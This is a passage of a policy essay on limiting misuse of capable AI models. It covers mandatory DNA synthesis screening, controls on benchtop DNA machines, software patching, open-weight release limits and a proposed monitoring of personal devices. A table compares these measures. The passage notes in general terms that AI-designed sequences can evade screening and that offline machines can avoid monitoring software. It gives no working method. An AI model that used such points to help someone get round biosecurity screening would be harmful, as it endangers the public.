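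Screening of nucleic acid orders in the United States grew out of voluntary industry efforts and reactive government steps (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill, would make it mandatory (The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). ARI (2026) describes proposed legislation that would make sellers check every order and customer and, without exposing private data, look for orders split between suppliers. Auditors would try to trick the screening systems, and companies that broke the rules could face fines. In June, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter (GEN, 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*).

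Laboratories can also make DNA on benchtop machines, which again raises the problem of monitoring a device that someone else owns. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* proposes that each machine check every sequence against a central database, receive compulsory updates, and refuse to make longer sequences if it loses its connection. This is much like Level 4 oversight software, but it would read DNA designs on a specialised machine rather than a family's messages, and it would affect far fewer people. Developers have also built a free, automated screening system that works with benchtop machines and protects customers' privacy, described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. They expect screening to keep credible pandemic agents from becoming widely accessible for many years, even as AI protein design gradually weakens it.

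Screening would fail sooner if AI showed people how to make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, which Amodei considers possible. He also thinks a defence against such a virus would take years to roll out even in the best case.

The best defence against cyberattacks is to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. A fix protects the software's users wherever an attack comes from, including a home computer that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical systems, but expect AI to be able to attack some of them before the fixes are finished. Project Glasswing's partners were finding flaws faster than people could fix them, which supports that worry.

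Lambert (2026), in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, disputes that governments should restrict open models and thinks a broad restriction could weaken cybersecurity. That is plausible for volunteers who maintain software and can't access Mythos, but it depends on how many of them would use an open model to find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

### When the model is already on a home computer

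Suppose a company publishes a model that can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. Thousands of people download it, and one student who wants to cause a pandemic keeps a copy on a computer that never goes online.

The exemption for small users covers this computer. Restrictions on research and hardware may delay better models, but the student already has a model that is good enough. Taking the file off public websites would make it harder for others to find, without affecting the student's copy.

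This is the strongest case for Level 4, but it depends on the software running on the student's computer. The student could avoid the software by using an old machine, so Level 4 would mainly catch careless users.

The student still has to obtain DNA or equipment, which gives a screening company or the police another chance to intervene. If the model helped with hacking instead, the targets would have to rely on patched software and on detecting the attack. Defences like these can reduce the need to monitor personal devices even after a release. They can't remove that need in every case, because a model might help someone find an attack that requires no controlled material and has no patch ready.

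| Measure | What it prevents | Whom it burdens | When it fails | Does it remove the need to monitor personal devices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate only industrial-scale compute | Large, undeclared training runs | Data-centre owners and AI developers | Dangerous training fits on small machines | Postpones it; no help after a release |
| Restrict research | Cheaper training of dangerous models | Thousands of researchers, and people who would benefit from their work | Discoveries leak, or AI does the research | Postpones it, perhaps for decades; no help after a release |
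| Slow hardware | More powerful home computers | Nearly all computer users | Methods keep improving | Postpones it, mainly if research also stops; no help after a release |
| Limit open-weight releases | Public access to dangerous models | Developers and people who use local models | One developer publishes a dangerous model, or someone steals it | Removes it only while no dangerous model gets out |
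| Screen DNA and repair software | Attacks, whichever model helped to plan them | DNA suppliers, laboratories and software maintainers | A threat evades screening, or attackers strike before repairs | Reduces it, even after a release |
| Monitor personal devices (Level 4) | Misuse by people who leave the software running | Nearly every device owner | Attackers use old, offline or altered machines | No: this is the monitoring itself, and determined attackers can avoid it |
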